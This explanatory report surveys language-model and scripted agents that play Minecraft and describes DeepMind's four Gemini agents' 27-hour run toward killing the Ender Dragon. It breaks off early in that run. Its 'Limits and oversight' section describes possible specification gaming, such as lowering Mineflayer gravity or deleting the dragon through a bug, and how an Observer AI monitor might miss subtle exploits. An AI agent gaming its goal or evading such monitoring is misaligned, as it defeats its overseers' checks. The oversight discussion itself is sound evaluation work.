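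An automatic curriculum uses GPT-4 to pick the next task. The prompt includes the agent's possessions, position and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 is told to propose a task that is new but not too hard, and it returns one in a fixed form, such as mining three iron ore. The prompt omits some information early on to keep the first tasks basic. For example, it includes health and hunger only after the agent has completed 15 tasks.

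GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task, and the bot runs it. If the task fails, GPT-4 gets back its code, the game's messages and any errors from the JavaScript interpreter, and writes a new version. After four failed versions, the curriculum switches to another task and may return to the failed one later.

A separate instance of GPT-4 decides whether a task has succeeded, a step that Wang and colleagues call self-verification. It uses the text description of the agent's state, so rotten flesh in the inventory counts as evidence that the agent killed a zombie. If the task has failed, it suggests what to do next. The researchers therefore don't have to write a test for every possible task, but the check is sometimes wrong, as when it did not count string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

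A program that passes goes into the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of it. The software turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 suggests how to do it, and the software retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest to that suggestion. In a check of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five 96.5 per cent of the time.

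### One skill from proposal to reuse

One printed example is a program for making a stone shovel, which takes one cobblestone and two sticks. After its early version failed, GPT-4 received two messages showing that the agent needed two more sticks and could not make them without two more planks. GPT-4 then wrote a version that counts the sticks and planks first. If there are too few, it mines an acacia log, cuts it into planks, makes the sticks and then crafts the shovel. Once the shovel is in the inventory, the task passes and the program enters the library.

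A later program can then run the whole sequence with one line. For example, the library's program for smelting five pieces of raw iron checks whether the agent is carrying a furnace. If not, it calls `craftFurnace`, another stored skill, so GPT-4 does not have to work out again how to make one. The program then puts the furnace in a free spot beside the agent and smelts the iron.

Stored skills can be narrower than their names suggest. The shovel program looks only for acacia, so in an oak forest it would probably fail unless the agent already had sticks. The library's program for making planks accepts seven kinds of log. Voyager instructs GPT-4 to write reusable functions, but it stores a program after one success in one place, which is weak evidence that the program will work elsewhere.

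The messages about missing sticks and planks came from the crafting function, not from Minecraft itself. Wang and colleagues had written them to give GPT-4 the reason an attempt had failed.

### How far Voyager got

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of code writing each time, and compared it with three general methods for language-model agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, Reflexion adds a review of past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. The researchers had to adapt all three to Minecraft themselves. The table shows the average number of rounds each method took to make its first tool of each kind, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

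| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none | none | none | none |
| Reflexion | none | none | none | none |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | none |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | none |
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Voyager also found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods. Wang and colleagues report that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster, but this was the easiest stage, and AutoGPT's results there varied enormously. For iron tools, Voyager was 6.4 times faster. They measured speed by the number of requests for code, not by time in the game. They did not compare Voyager directly with agents that play from the screen, such as VPT, because Voyager uses Mineflayer and doesn't have to see or aim.

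In a second test, Voyager started in a new world with no items and had to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, after about 19 rounds on average. Without its skill library, it succeeded in 11, after about 30 rounds. The library therefore mostly saved time on these tasks, since GPT-4 could write nearly all the necessary code from scratch. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own and succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library.

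Voyager made a diamond pickaxe every time in this test, although only one of its three main runs had produced any diamond tool. This is probably because it chose its own tasks in the main runs, and many of those tasks involved other items, such as fishing rods and iron boots.

Killing the dragon was not Voyager's goal, and it never came close. One run picked up an ender pearl, but none of the three item lists contains obsidian or anything from the Nether. Voyager's own instructions were an obstacle because they ruled out tasks that involve building or placing blocks, such as making a Nether portal. They did so because the self-verification step could not tell from text whether a structure was right. Voyager did build a portal in a separate demonstration, where people looked at the result and gave corrections or broke the job into smaller steps.

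### Which parts of Voyager mattered

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of Voyager one at a time and counted how many different items it found. Replacing the curriculum with a random order of tasks cut the count by 93 per cent, since many tasks came up before the agent had the tools for them. Removing self-verification cut it by 73 per cent. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5.

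Without the skill library, Voyager kept up with the full version at first and then levelled off. This is better evidence for the library than the table above, where the differences between 21 and 29 rounds, and between one diamond tool and none, could be due to chance because each version had only three runs.

The agent also found more kinds of item with the automatic curriculum than with a handwritten list of ten tasks leading from three logs to a diamond. This comparison favored the automatic curriculum, which told the agent to look for variety, so the result does not show that GPT-4 plans a route to a fixed goal better than a person does.

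### Planners, written knowledge and memory

Other researchers had the language model make plans and left the movements to another system. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (DEPS; Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) paired a language model with a controller, a separately trained policy that carries out short goals such as mining a log. When a step fails, DEPS describes the situation in words, and the language model explains the error and revises the plan. Another network estimates how long each possible next goal would take, so the agent can do the quickest one first.

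On 71 tasks, DEPS succeeded 49 per cent of the time on average, compared with 26 per cent for the best of the other planners tested. Much of this success came from revising plans. On the most basic tasks, the success rate rose from 29 per cent without revisions to 80 per cent with as many revisions as the model's memory allowed. But DEPS found a diamond in only 0.59 per cent of its ten-minute games. In a text-only version of Minecraft, which keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no controller, it found a diamond half the time, so carrying out the plans was a larger problem than making them.

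*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added written knowledge by letting its agent look things up in the players' wiki and a full list of recipes. When asked for an item, the language model finds what the item requires, then what those ingredients require, and so on until it reaches things that need no ingredients. The agent then works through this tree of requirements from the bottom up. It chooses its actions from a fixed list of commands, such as "explore", "approach", "mine" and "craft", and keeps summaries of the command sequences that worked.

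This agent obtained all 262 items that Zhu and colleagues count in the Overworld. Earlier agents had obtained 78 of them. On the diamond task, its success rate was 47.5 percentage points above the previous best of about 20 per cent. The gain over agents like VPT is hard to attribute to planning alone, because a single command from this agent can do work that VPT had to do one key press at a time.

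The team behind DEPS then added a memory. JARVIS-1 (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) plays with keyboard and mouse and stores each successful plan with the task and a picture of the situation. When it meets a similar task in similar surroundings, it retrieves the old plan as an example. Before acting, the language model also works through its new plan and predicts what items the agent will have after each step, which can reveal a missing ingredient.

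JARVIS-1 made a diamond pickaxe in 6.2 per cent of 20-minute games and 12.5 per cent of hour-long ones. The extra 40 minutes raised VPT's rate only from 2.5 to 3 per cent. Pickaxes wear out, and JARVIS-1 could plan a replacement, whereas VPT tended to carry on with the wrong tool or craft things it did not need.

The researchers also tested JARVIS-1 with different language models. GPT-4 did only slightly better than the weaker ChatGPT, and Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did much worse than either. After extra training on Minecraft text, a version with only 13 billion parameters roughly matched ChatGPT. For planning, then, knowledge of the game mattered more than model size. Voyager's results were different, because GPT-4 also had to write working code.

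*Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) stores recipes as a graph that links each item to the things it can make, and keeps records of both failed and successful attempts. A language model periodically compares the current situation with these past attempts and decides whether the agent should continue, move to the next step or make a new plan. STEVE-1, the instruction-following policy built on VPT, carries out the steps with keyboard and mouse actions. On diamond tasks, Optimus-1 succeeded 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for JARVIS-1 and 17 per cent for human players. The gap with human players was much wider on iron tasks, where Optimus-1 succeeded 47 per cent of the time and humans 86 per cent.

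### Why the results stay in the Overworld

Faldor and colleagues note that reported results in this line of work centre on the Overworld and typically end with diamond tools. This is partly because of the tasks researchers chose. The DEPS and JARVIS-1 tests draw on a collection of tasks about items that players can obtain in the Overworld, and Zhu and colleagues defined their milestone as obtaining every Overworld item. Items are also easy to check for, since the software only has to look in the inventory.

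DEPS also had at most ten minutes for each task, and JARVIS-1 based its time limits on how long people take to get each item. Under such limits, an agent that finds diamonds in a tenth of its games or less would almost never reach a Nether fortress, so most attempts at a test there would score zero.

### Groups of agents

All of these systems play alone, though some share a memory during practice. Project Sid (2024), by the company Altera, simulated societies of ten to more than a thousand agents in Minecraft. The agents took on different jobs and followed or changed shared rules. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White and colleagues, 2025) gave agents joint tasks in cooking, crafting and building. Communication was the main bottleneck, and performance fell by as much as 15 per cent when the agents had to explain detailed plans to one another. Neither study had agents try to kill the dragon.

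*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether agents can use one another's skills. Three agents play in separate copies of the same world. At the end of each game day, each agent reviews what happened and saves useful programs, which the others can call from the next morning. Only the agent that wrote a program can change it.

Agents share written lessons differently. Every two game days, a language model merges their notes, combining duplicates and looking for the reason when two notes conflict. For instance, a rule may work only during the day. Facts that matter to only one agent, such as where it left a chest, stay in that agent's private memory.

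Yuan and colleagues ran ten groups on Hard difficulty for 30 game days each, or about ten hours of game time. Their main tests used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese language model. They compared OpenKAGE with the same language model working without any long-term memory or skill library, and with their own versions of Voyager and Echo. Echo stores successful tasks and devises new ones by analogy.

| Method | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents that entered the Nether |
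|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 228.9 | 1 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 73.6 | 26 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Model without memory or skills | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The agents used the shared library heavily. By day 30 each agent could call about 132 skills, about 44 of which it had written itself, and more than 60 per cent of all skill calls were to programs written by other agents. Of these borrowed programs, 94 per cent ran without an error, though that doesn't mean they all did what they were meant to do.

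It is less clear how much the sharing helped. When the researchers switched off only the sharing, two of the 30 agents still got obsidian, compared with six when it was on, and one entered the Nether. That difference in obsidian could easily be chance, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to show which component is responsible. Results also varied with the language model. OpenKAGE agents got obsidian with all four models tested, while agents without memory never did. With two of the models, however, fewer OpenKAGE agents than agents without memory made diamond tools.

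The stored knowledge was also of some use to a different model. The researchers gave one group's library and notes to new agents running GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model. Seven of the nine found diamonds and one got obsidian, compared with three of nine that found diamonds when starting with nothing.

Yuan and colleagues ran Voyager on Hard difficulty, with a different language model and without the original's ready-made functions for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. Its poor performance may reflect the loss of those functions as much as any weakness in its method.

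### What people supplied

DeepMind's claim for the Gemini run rests partly on the help its agents did not receive, so the amount of help earlier systems had matters for comparison. Yuan and colleagues object in particular to Voyager's `mineBlock` function, which finds every matching block within 32 blocks, even those behind solid rock, and then makes one further call that does the walking, digging and collecting. They say they gave their own agents no such composite functions, although their list of available calls includes the same collecting function for small batches.

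Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *MineNPC-Task* that hidden shortcuts have made earlier Minecraft agents hard to compare. Their test forbids administrator commands, inspecting the seed and searching beyond the part of the world that the game has loaded, but an agent can still detect ore behind a wall. Under these rules, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) failed 71 of 216 small steps in tasks that experienced players had set, even though it could ask the players for clarification.

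Across the systems in this section, people supplied five kinds of help:

- Ready-made actions. Voyager had handwritten functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting, fighting and using chests, in addition to Mineflayer's pathfinding. Ghost in the Minecraft had its list of commands, and DEPS, JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 had trained controllers.
- Knowledge of the game beyond what the language model had already learned. Ghost in the Minecraft could consult the wiki and the recipes, DEPS received example plans, and Optimus-1 had a training phase in which it got extra information about a few long tasks. Voyager's instructions mention that iron ore is usually underground.
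- Goals. People chose the test tasks for DEPS, JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1. Voyager and the OpenKAGE agents set their own, but within written instructions about what to aim for.
- Explanations of failure, such as Voyager's messages about missing sticks and planks.
- Easier conditions. Voyager and the OpenKAGE agents kept their possessions when they died, so a death cost them far less than it costs an ordinary player. In nine of its eleven groups of tasks, JARVIS-1 started with an iron axe.

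## Bots and agents that had killed the dragon before October 2026

None of the research systems described so far came close to killing the dragon, but a hand-written hobbyist bot called AltoClef killed it in 2021, according to its makers. Two community projects that used AI models also reported kills shortly before DeepMind published its own.

These projects differ most in how the next action is chosen. A scripted bot follows only rules that people wrote, while a model-driven agent uses a trained model for at least some of its choices. Both count as agents, and the difference between them can be small. For example, the runners-up in the 2021 MineRL competition had a model-driven agent, although it used a learned program only for chopping trees.

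The table gives the main facts about the three kills, as far as the available accounts go.

| | AltoClef | AI Bengineering | Malde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 May 2021 | 15 September 2026 | By 13 October 2026 |
| What chose the next action | Hand-written rules | Claude Opus 5 | A planner and an action-selection model |
| What people had written | Everything | 37 high-level tools | Not given |
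| Seed | Not given | Not given | Fixed speedrun seed |
| Difficulty | Not given | Normal | Peaceful |
| Duration | Under three hours | Not given | Not given |
| Public record | Code and a video | Code and a dataset | Code |

### AltoClef

AltoClef is a mod that runs inside a player's copy of Minecraft and takes over the controls. *altoclef*, the project's introduction, says it became "the first bot to beat Minecraft fully autonomously" on 24 May 2021 and links to a video of the run. Ecosyste.ms' *altoclef*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, dates the code repository to December 2020. A person starts the bot with one command, given as `@gamer` in AltoClef's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the makers say it can then finish the game with no user input.

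The makers describe AltoClef as able to do any fairly simple job that breaks down into smaller ones. Making an iron pickaxe shows how this kind of splitting works:

1. The pickaxe takes three iron ingots and two sticks. If the bot has neither, it sets the pickaxe aside and takes on two smaller tasks, getting ingots and getting sticks.
2. Ingots take iron ore and a furnace. The ore takes a stone pickaxe, which takes stone, which takes a wooden pickaxe.
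3. The chain ends at something the bot can collect with bare hands, a log. Once it has the log, it works back up the chain, finishing each task in turn, until it can craft the iron pickaxe.

Ghost in the Minecraft worked through a similar tree of requirements but used a language model to find out what each item needed. AltoClef's programmers wrote that knowledge into the code. By their count, the bot can obtain more than 400 items from a fresh start, including diamond armour and cake.

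To finish the game, the bot needs to know not only how to get items but also which ones to get and where to take them. In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *BlockStep, an A\*, algorithm toward Minecraft optimal world traversal for speedrunning*, Braam (2022) explains that AltoClef's makers gave it a detailed plan of subgoals to follow in order. Some of these are unnecessary, so the bot could never beat the human speed record by following the plan. Other hand-written routines dodge projectiles and keep monsters away while the bot carries out its current task.

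AltoClef moves using Baritone, a pathfinding program that other volunteers first released in 2018. Baritone uses A\*, a standard search method from the 1960s. A\* gives each position n a score, f(n) = g(n) + h(n). In a game, g(n) can be the time taken to reach n from the start, and h(n) an estimate of the time from n to the goal. The search repeatedly takes the position with the lowest score from a list and adds its neighbours to the list, until the goal has the lowest score. If the estimate is never too high, the route is the fastest one that the permitted moves allow.

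Baritone allows only eight walking directions, 45 degrees apart. Minecraft reads the controls every 50 milliseconds, so a jump can start up to 50 milliseconds late. Baritone's programmers would have to work out, for each direction, an area from which even a late jump lands safely, so they kept to the eight safest directions. Braam's program, BlockStep, allows more directions and found a faster route than Baritone in 85 per cent of tests. On the longest routes, about 140 metres, both programs sometimes got stuck.

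No part of AltoClef learns. It has no policy trained on examples or rewards, no world model and no language model. It can respond to what it finds only in ways its programmers anticipated. If it walks into lava and dies, it will do the same in the same situation until someone edits the code. Its programmers could improve it by watching failed runs and fixing what had gone wrong.

Braam reports that AltoClef completed the game in less than three hours, but does not say whether this was the run of 24 May. He considers this time comparable to that of most human beginners, which is hard to reconcile with the 45-hour median on HowLongToBeat. The four Gemini agents took about nine times as long as AltoClef. A scripted bot can be as fast as AltoClef because people solved most of its problems beforehand and it never has to stop to write a program. AltoClef also reads game data that lets it see through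 obstacles, an advantage it shares with agents that use Mineflayer but not with human players.

The bot's kill came a year before Fan and colleagues listed the dragon among their "moonshot goals" for MineDojo. They wanted agents that could learn a wide range of tasks from videos, wiki pages and forum posts, so a bot with the route in its code would not have met their aim. Their estimate of hundreds of thousands of steps is reasonable, since three hours at Minecraft's 20 updates a second is 216,000 updates.

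### Another scripted bot

At least one other hobbyist has claimed to have built a scripted bot that finishes the game. The gaming site Sportskeeda describes a bot by a Reddit user called Yanniway, who posted a 47-second video of it killing the dragon. The bot waits by the central pillar until the dragon comes close, then kills it with several exploding beds. The bot loses one heart of health and restores it by eating a steak. Yanniway says that if the bot doesn't have enough beds, it climbs the obsidian pillars and destroys the end crystals instead.

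The video is good evidence that the bot can win the final fight, but only Yanniway's word supports the claim that it can play from start to finish. Sportskeeda also writes that viewers can see the bot receiving "live commands", which would matter a great deal if a person was typing them. The same article describes the kill as automatic, so the commands may be the bot's own log appearing on the screen.

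### Claude Opus 5 with 37 tools

Two model-driven kills followed in 2026. The only available description of either is DeepMind's, in one sentence and two reference-list entries of the paper by Faldor and colleagues. The entries cite the makers' published code, which DeepMind consulted on 13 October.

The first project is by a developer or group called AI Bengineering. Its agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, killed the dragon on 15 September using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. It played alone on Normal difficulty, one level above the Gemini agents' setting.

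The project is called Mine AI MCP. MCP usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The model receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs, such as a block type and a quantity. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and inputs, and the software runs it and sends back the result.

A Mineflayer call typically covers one basic action, such as digging a single block. The player has to be within reach of the block, and the agent's program has to equip the right pickaxe. A high-level tool for collecting iron could handle everything from finding the ore to picking up what drops, much like Voyager's `mineBlock` function.

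The difference is greater for a job that requires some reasoning, such as finding the stronghold. With Mineflayer, one call throws an eye of ender, and the agent must write its own code to track the flights and calculate where they cross. A tool for the same job could return the stronghold's coordinates, but then the person who wrote the tool would have done the geometry.

Ready-made tools can also handle problems so that the model never encounters them. If ore often lies next to lava, a careful programmer will have made the mining tool check for lava first. An agent that writes its own programs may discover the danger only by losing everything it carries, and then have to work out a fix. But an agent that has only ready-made tools cannot do anything they do not cover.

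Faldor and colleagues do not list the 37 tools, and "high-level" could describe tools that do very different amounts of the work. A tool that crafts one item would do little more than Mineflayer's own crafting function, while a tool that kills the dragon would leave Claude almost nothing to decide in the final fight. The number of tools suggests that each handled a fairly small part of the job. Claude would still have had to choose the order of the steps, judge when it was ready for the next one and respond when a tool failed.

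The description also omits the seed, the duration and the number of deaths. The reference list identifies one "run that defeated the Ender Dragon", so the project may have had others that did not. A success rate would help show how reliable the agent was, but DeepMind gives none.

### Malde's agent on a known map without monsters

The second project, by R. Malde, paired a planner with an action-selection model, a division of work similar to that in DEPS and HiSTEVE. Malde called the project "Astra and JEV Minecraft agent", so one of the models was probably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Faldor and colleagues do not identify either model. Malde created the repository on 20 September 2026, but DeepMind's account does not date the kill.

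The agent played on a fixed speedrun seed in Peaceful difficulty. Each setting removes a large part of the task, and together they may remove even more.

A fixed seed removes the need to search the world. There are 2⁶⁴ possible seeds (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), so a random world is almost certainly new to the player, and Braam explains that the landscape around the starting point does not reveal what lies further away. He notes that if worlds repeated often enough, the best way to speedrun would be to explore one fully, plan the ideal route and keep generating worlds until that one reappeared. A player who can choose the seed can use this strategy without waiting for the world to come up again.

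It is unclear whether Malde gave the agent a map or a route. The seed would have helped even without one, because speedrunners choose seeds where the things they need, such as a village, a pool of lava and a stronghold, are close together. An agent that wandered about would be more likely to come across them.

Peaceful difficulty removes the attacking monsters, which caused most of the Gemini team's deaths. Without them, an agent can explore caves and travel at night much more safely, and it is far less likely to die and lose its possessions.

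But Peaceful also removes blazes, and without them a player normally can't make the eyes of ender needed to open the portal to the End. Faldor and colleagues do not explain how Malde's agent got around this.

The choice of seed offers a possible answer. Each of the portal's twelve sockets has a 10 per cent chance of already containing an eye, independently of the others. The number of eyes a player has to supply therefore follows a binomial distribution:

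P(x eyes needed) = C(12, x) × 0.9ˣ × 0.1¹²⁻ˣ

Here C(12, x) is the number of ways to choose which x sockets are empty. A player needs all twelve eyes in about 28 per cent of worlds, and ten or fewer in about 34 per cent. The chance of needing none is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion, but there are so many possible seeds that Braam calculates each version of the game should have about 18 million such worlds.

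In one of those worlds, the portal is open from the start, so players need no blaze rods or ender pearls and never have to enter the Nether. They only have to prepare for the fight, walk to the stronghold, go through the portal and kill the dragon. This is an inference from the game's rules, since DeepMind's account does not describe the portal. An open portal would explain how Malde's agent finished without blazes, and would mean that it skipped the middle of the usual route.

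### Fights that begin in the arena

Researchers had also tested language-model agents against the dragon without requiring them to reach it on their own. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025) describes three boss fights for teams of agents, one in each dimension, with the Ender Dragon as the boss of the End. Before the fight, one call to a language model divides a supply of equipment among the agents. The software then teleports them to the arena and creates the end crystals. During the fight, the agents receive the dragon's health and the number of remaining crystals through the game's chat.

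This arrangement tests whether agents can cooperate in a fight, which is part of the problem because the team has to destroy the crystals before it attacks the dragon. It leaves out everything before the End, including gathering equipment. The agents also don't have to discover that the crystals are healing the dragon, because the chat messages draw attention to the crystals.

Even with a recent model, attempts at the whole route sometimes failed. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra with an added memory system reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to the dragon.

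## What the four Gemini agents were given

Faldor and colleagues gave their four agents a single goal, along with a Minecraft library and a pathfinding plugin. The agents' other tools were the ones they use for ordinary software work.

### The model and its harness

All four agents ran Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. A second post by Kavukcuoglu announced its release to developers, companies, scientists and the public on 13 October, two days before DeepMind's paper. Outsiders can therefore, in principle, repeat the run with the same model.

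A language model only produces text, so it relies on a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The Gemini agents had a harness meant for programming, while Voyager's was built for Minecraft, with a curriculum that proposed tasks and a store of skills. Each Gemini agent worked on its own cloud machine, where it had a shell (a command line for running programs and managing files), a file editor and web search. It could therefore keep a program in a file and correct a few lines after a failure instead of rewriting all of it.

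A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a day of code and output can easily exceed that limit. The harness therefore used context compaction, which replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary. Summaries lose details, such as the coordinates of a chest, so each agent also had a private memory for its own notes and access to a memory that all four shared.

The agents could also talk through Minecraft's chat, which suits urgent messages such as a call for help. Shared notes work better for facts that stay useful for hours, because an agent that was busy or dead when a teammate found a fortress could still look up the location later.

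Web search could have helped the agents a lot, since the players' wiki explains every step of the route. But no program, chat message or report from the run mentions a web source. This is good evidence that the agents did not depend on the web, though an agent could have read a page without mentioning it. They had less need to search than a new player would, because the model had already learned a lot about Minecraft in training.

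### The game

The agents played on a standard Minecraft server with these settings:

| Setting | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Java Edition 1.20.4 | Mineflayer supports it |
| Mode | Survival | Players gather their own materials and can die |
| Difficulty | Easy | Monsters attack but do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger cannot kill |
| World | Random seed | Nobody had explored the map beforehand |
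| Cheat commands | Disabled | Players cannot use commands to teleport or give themselves items |
| Saving | Every five minutes | A server crash should undo only a few minutes of play |

Unlike Voyager and the OpenKAGE agents, the four Gemini agents dropped their items when they died, as players ordinarily do in Minecraft. Recovering one another's items became part of their strategy.

### The library and the plugin

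Mineflayer is a library from PrismarineJS, a group of open-source developers. It connects to a server as a player would, but without a screen. Its reference manual, *API*, lists what a program can read and do. A program can read the player's position, health, food level and inventory, the surrounding blocks, and which creatures are nearby.

The lowest-level action available is `bot.setControlState`, which works much like holding down a key, so a program can make the player walk forward or jump. Other functions complete a small job, such as digging or placing one block, or crafting an item from a recipe. `bot.attack` strikes a creature, but the agent has to write code for the rest of the fight, including when to approach, retreat or eat.

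According to its documentation, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, the pathfinding plugin uses A\*, the same search method as AltoClef's Baritone, and updates the route when the surroundings change. By default it can dig through obstacles, build a pillar to climb, jump across gaps and drop up to four blocks. It can also swim and avoid types of creature specified in the program. Its built-in precautions include not breaking blocks that touch water or lava. A later section considers whether such a plugin counts as a game-specific tool.

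Other plugins would have automated more of the game. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, the library's introduction, recommends add-ons for fighting, eating, managing armour, choosing tools, collecting blocks and aiming bows. The Gemini agents had none of these. Faldor and colleagues say the agents had the standard published library, the pathfinding plugin and no other human-written tools. To shoot an end crystal off a pillar, an agent therefore had to work out the aim itself.

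### One cycle of play

Like Voyager, the agents played by writing code. To mine iron, for example, an agent could go through the following cycle:

1. The agent writes a short JavaScript program. The program calls `bot.findBlocks` to locate iron ore and the pathfinding plugin to walk up to it. It then puts a stone pickaxe in the player's hand, digs the ore and prints the inventory.
2. The agent sends the program to its Mineflayer bot through a command-line client, a small piece of software that it runs from the shell. The bot carries out the program in the game.
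3. The client waits for the result up to a time limit, which is 60 seconds unless the agent changes it.
4. The agent reads the text that comes back. If the inventory contains raw iron, it can move on to smelting. If not, it has to find out why and write another program.

The first version of such a program can easily fail. By default, `bot.findBlocks` searches only within 16 blocks of the player, so it may miss ore further away. A program that starts digging a second block before finishing the first gets an error. Digging also leaves the iron on the ground, where the player has to walk over it to pick it up.

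The function that looks up crafting recipes leaves out those that need a crafting table unless the program specifies which table to use. An agent with all the materials for a pickaxe could therefore get an empty list and conclude that it was missing something. Voyager had a prewritten crafting function that explained such failures, but the Gemini agents had to diagnose them on their own.

Of the 2,783 programs the team wrote, 22 per cent ended in an error. The share that failed at their task was probably higher, because a program written to collect iron can finish without an error and still collect none.

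The four agents ran 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, an average of one per agent every 141 seconds. Each agent had a program running about 40 per cent of the time, so the mean program length was about 56 seconds. The median was only 33.5 seconds, so some programs must have run much longer than most.

The other 85 seconds or so of each cycle presumably went mostly to reading results, thinking and writing the next program. The game does not pause during this time. A player with no program running generally stands where the last program left it, and a monster can kill it long before the agent can respond. An agent can reduce the danger by ending each program with the player somewhere safe, such as behind a wall of blocks.

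The same delay affects fights. DreamerV3 chose an action about 20 times a second, so it could react to an attack as it happened. A Gemini agent had to decide in advance how its program should react. Mineflayer can notify a running program when the player's health changes or a new creature appears, and the program can then raise a shield or run away almost at once, but only if the agent has written code for that situation. AltoClef's programmers also had to write reactions in advance, but the Gemini agents corrected their own code, often within minutes and during the game.

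### What the instructions prescribed

The agents' instructions had two parts. The first was a single paragraph that gave them their objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon. The second was a set of general rules for working, which contained nothing about Minecraft:

- Verify results. After a program for crafting a bucket, for example, the agent should check that there is a bucket in the inventory.
- Build tools. When an agent needs the same code repeatedly, it should turn the code into something it can use again.
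- Record lessons, so that an agent does not have to rediscover the cause of an old failure.
- Report honestly. This matters in a team, because an agent that wrongly reports putting six ender pearls in a chest can ruin the plans of the other three.
- Do not exploit flaws in the game or the set-up.

DeepMind says the agents received no skill library. This is correct in that they started without any stored programs and had no software like Voyager's to describe and retrieve programs for them. But an agent that follows the rules on building tools and recording lessons will end up with something similar. The agents wrote the contents themselves, but people advised them to build up such a collection.

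It is hard to tell how much the advice mattered. Programmers normally keep reusable code and notes, so a capable coding agent might have done both without being told. DeepMind describes only one run, so these agents cannot be compared with a team that had the objective but not the general rules.

The instructions left every decision about the game to the agents, with no route, list of items to collect or advice on fighting. The agents had to decide when they had enough armour to enter the Nether, how to look for a fortress, and whether to go back for a dead player's possessions. Dreamer 4, in contrast, followed a hand-written sequence of 25 tasks just to reach diamonds.

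The agents also had to organise themselves. People chose to have four players with a shared memory, but nobody appointed a leader or assigned roles. The team could stay together, send one member ahead or have all four do the same job. Each choice has drawbacks. Four players who gather wood separately may duplicate work, and a player who explores alone has nobody nearby to rescue its items.

### Limits and oversight

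DeepMind made some kinds of cheating technically difficult. Cheat commands were disabled on the server, and no agent used a server command. An agent's in-game programs could control only its own character, not a teammate's, and could not start other processes or write files. These restrictions did not apply on the agents' own cloud machines, where they needed the shell and file editor to write their programs.

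Such limits do not cover everything, so the rule against exploiting flaws had a practical purpose. Mineflayer simulates the player's movement itself, and its manual describes settings for gravity, jump speed and falling speed that users can change at their own risk. If the server accepted the movement, a program that lowered gravity might carry a player across a gap too wide to jump normally. The library also has functions for flying and for adding items to the inventory, although the manual warns that these often require creative mode, in which players have unlimited materials.

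DeepMind had a fifth agent, the Observer, follow the session as an independent witness. It took no part in the hunt for the dragon. It looked for cheating and for specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that used a bug to delete the dragon might satisfy a check that the dragon was gone without having beaten it.

The Observer found no cheating or specification gaming, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs by hand. This is reasonable evidence that the team played fairly, but both checks could have missed a subtle exploit, because the sample covered only part of the record and the Observer, as an AI agent, could have misjudged what it saw. DeepMind recorded every program, message and game event, so a fuller review would be possible.

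The researchers could also follow the game on a live dashboard and pause or stop it. Faldor and colleagues report that they never needed to step in.

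## The 27-hour run

The four players moved through the early stages of the game quickly and then got stuck twice, once for six hours and once for thirteen. The table shows when the team reached each milestone, according to Faldor and colleagues.

| Milestone | Time into the run | Time since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0h06 | 0h06 |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0h14 | 0h08 |
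| Flint and steel | 1h04 | 0h50 |
| Nether portal | 1h42 | 0h38 |
| Nether fortress | 2h57 | 1h15 |
| Ender pearls | 3h06 | 0h09 |
| Blaze rods | 4h17 | 1h11 |
| Eyes of ender | 10h43 | 6h26 |
| Stronghold | 13h17 | 2h34 |
| The End | 13h33 | 0h16 |
| Tenth end crystal destroyed | 26h34 | 13h01 |
| Dragon killed | 27h14 | 0h40 |

The waits for the eyes of ender and the tenth crystal took a total of 19 hours and 27 minutes, or 71 per cent of the run.

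### The first four hours

The Gemini team had iron tools after 14 minutes, about as fast as Dreamer 4 in the minority of games where it made an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 played alone and from the screen, so the team's opening was competent but not unusually quick.

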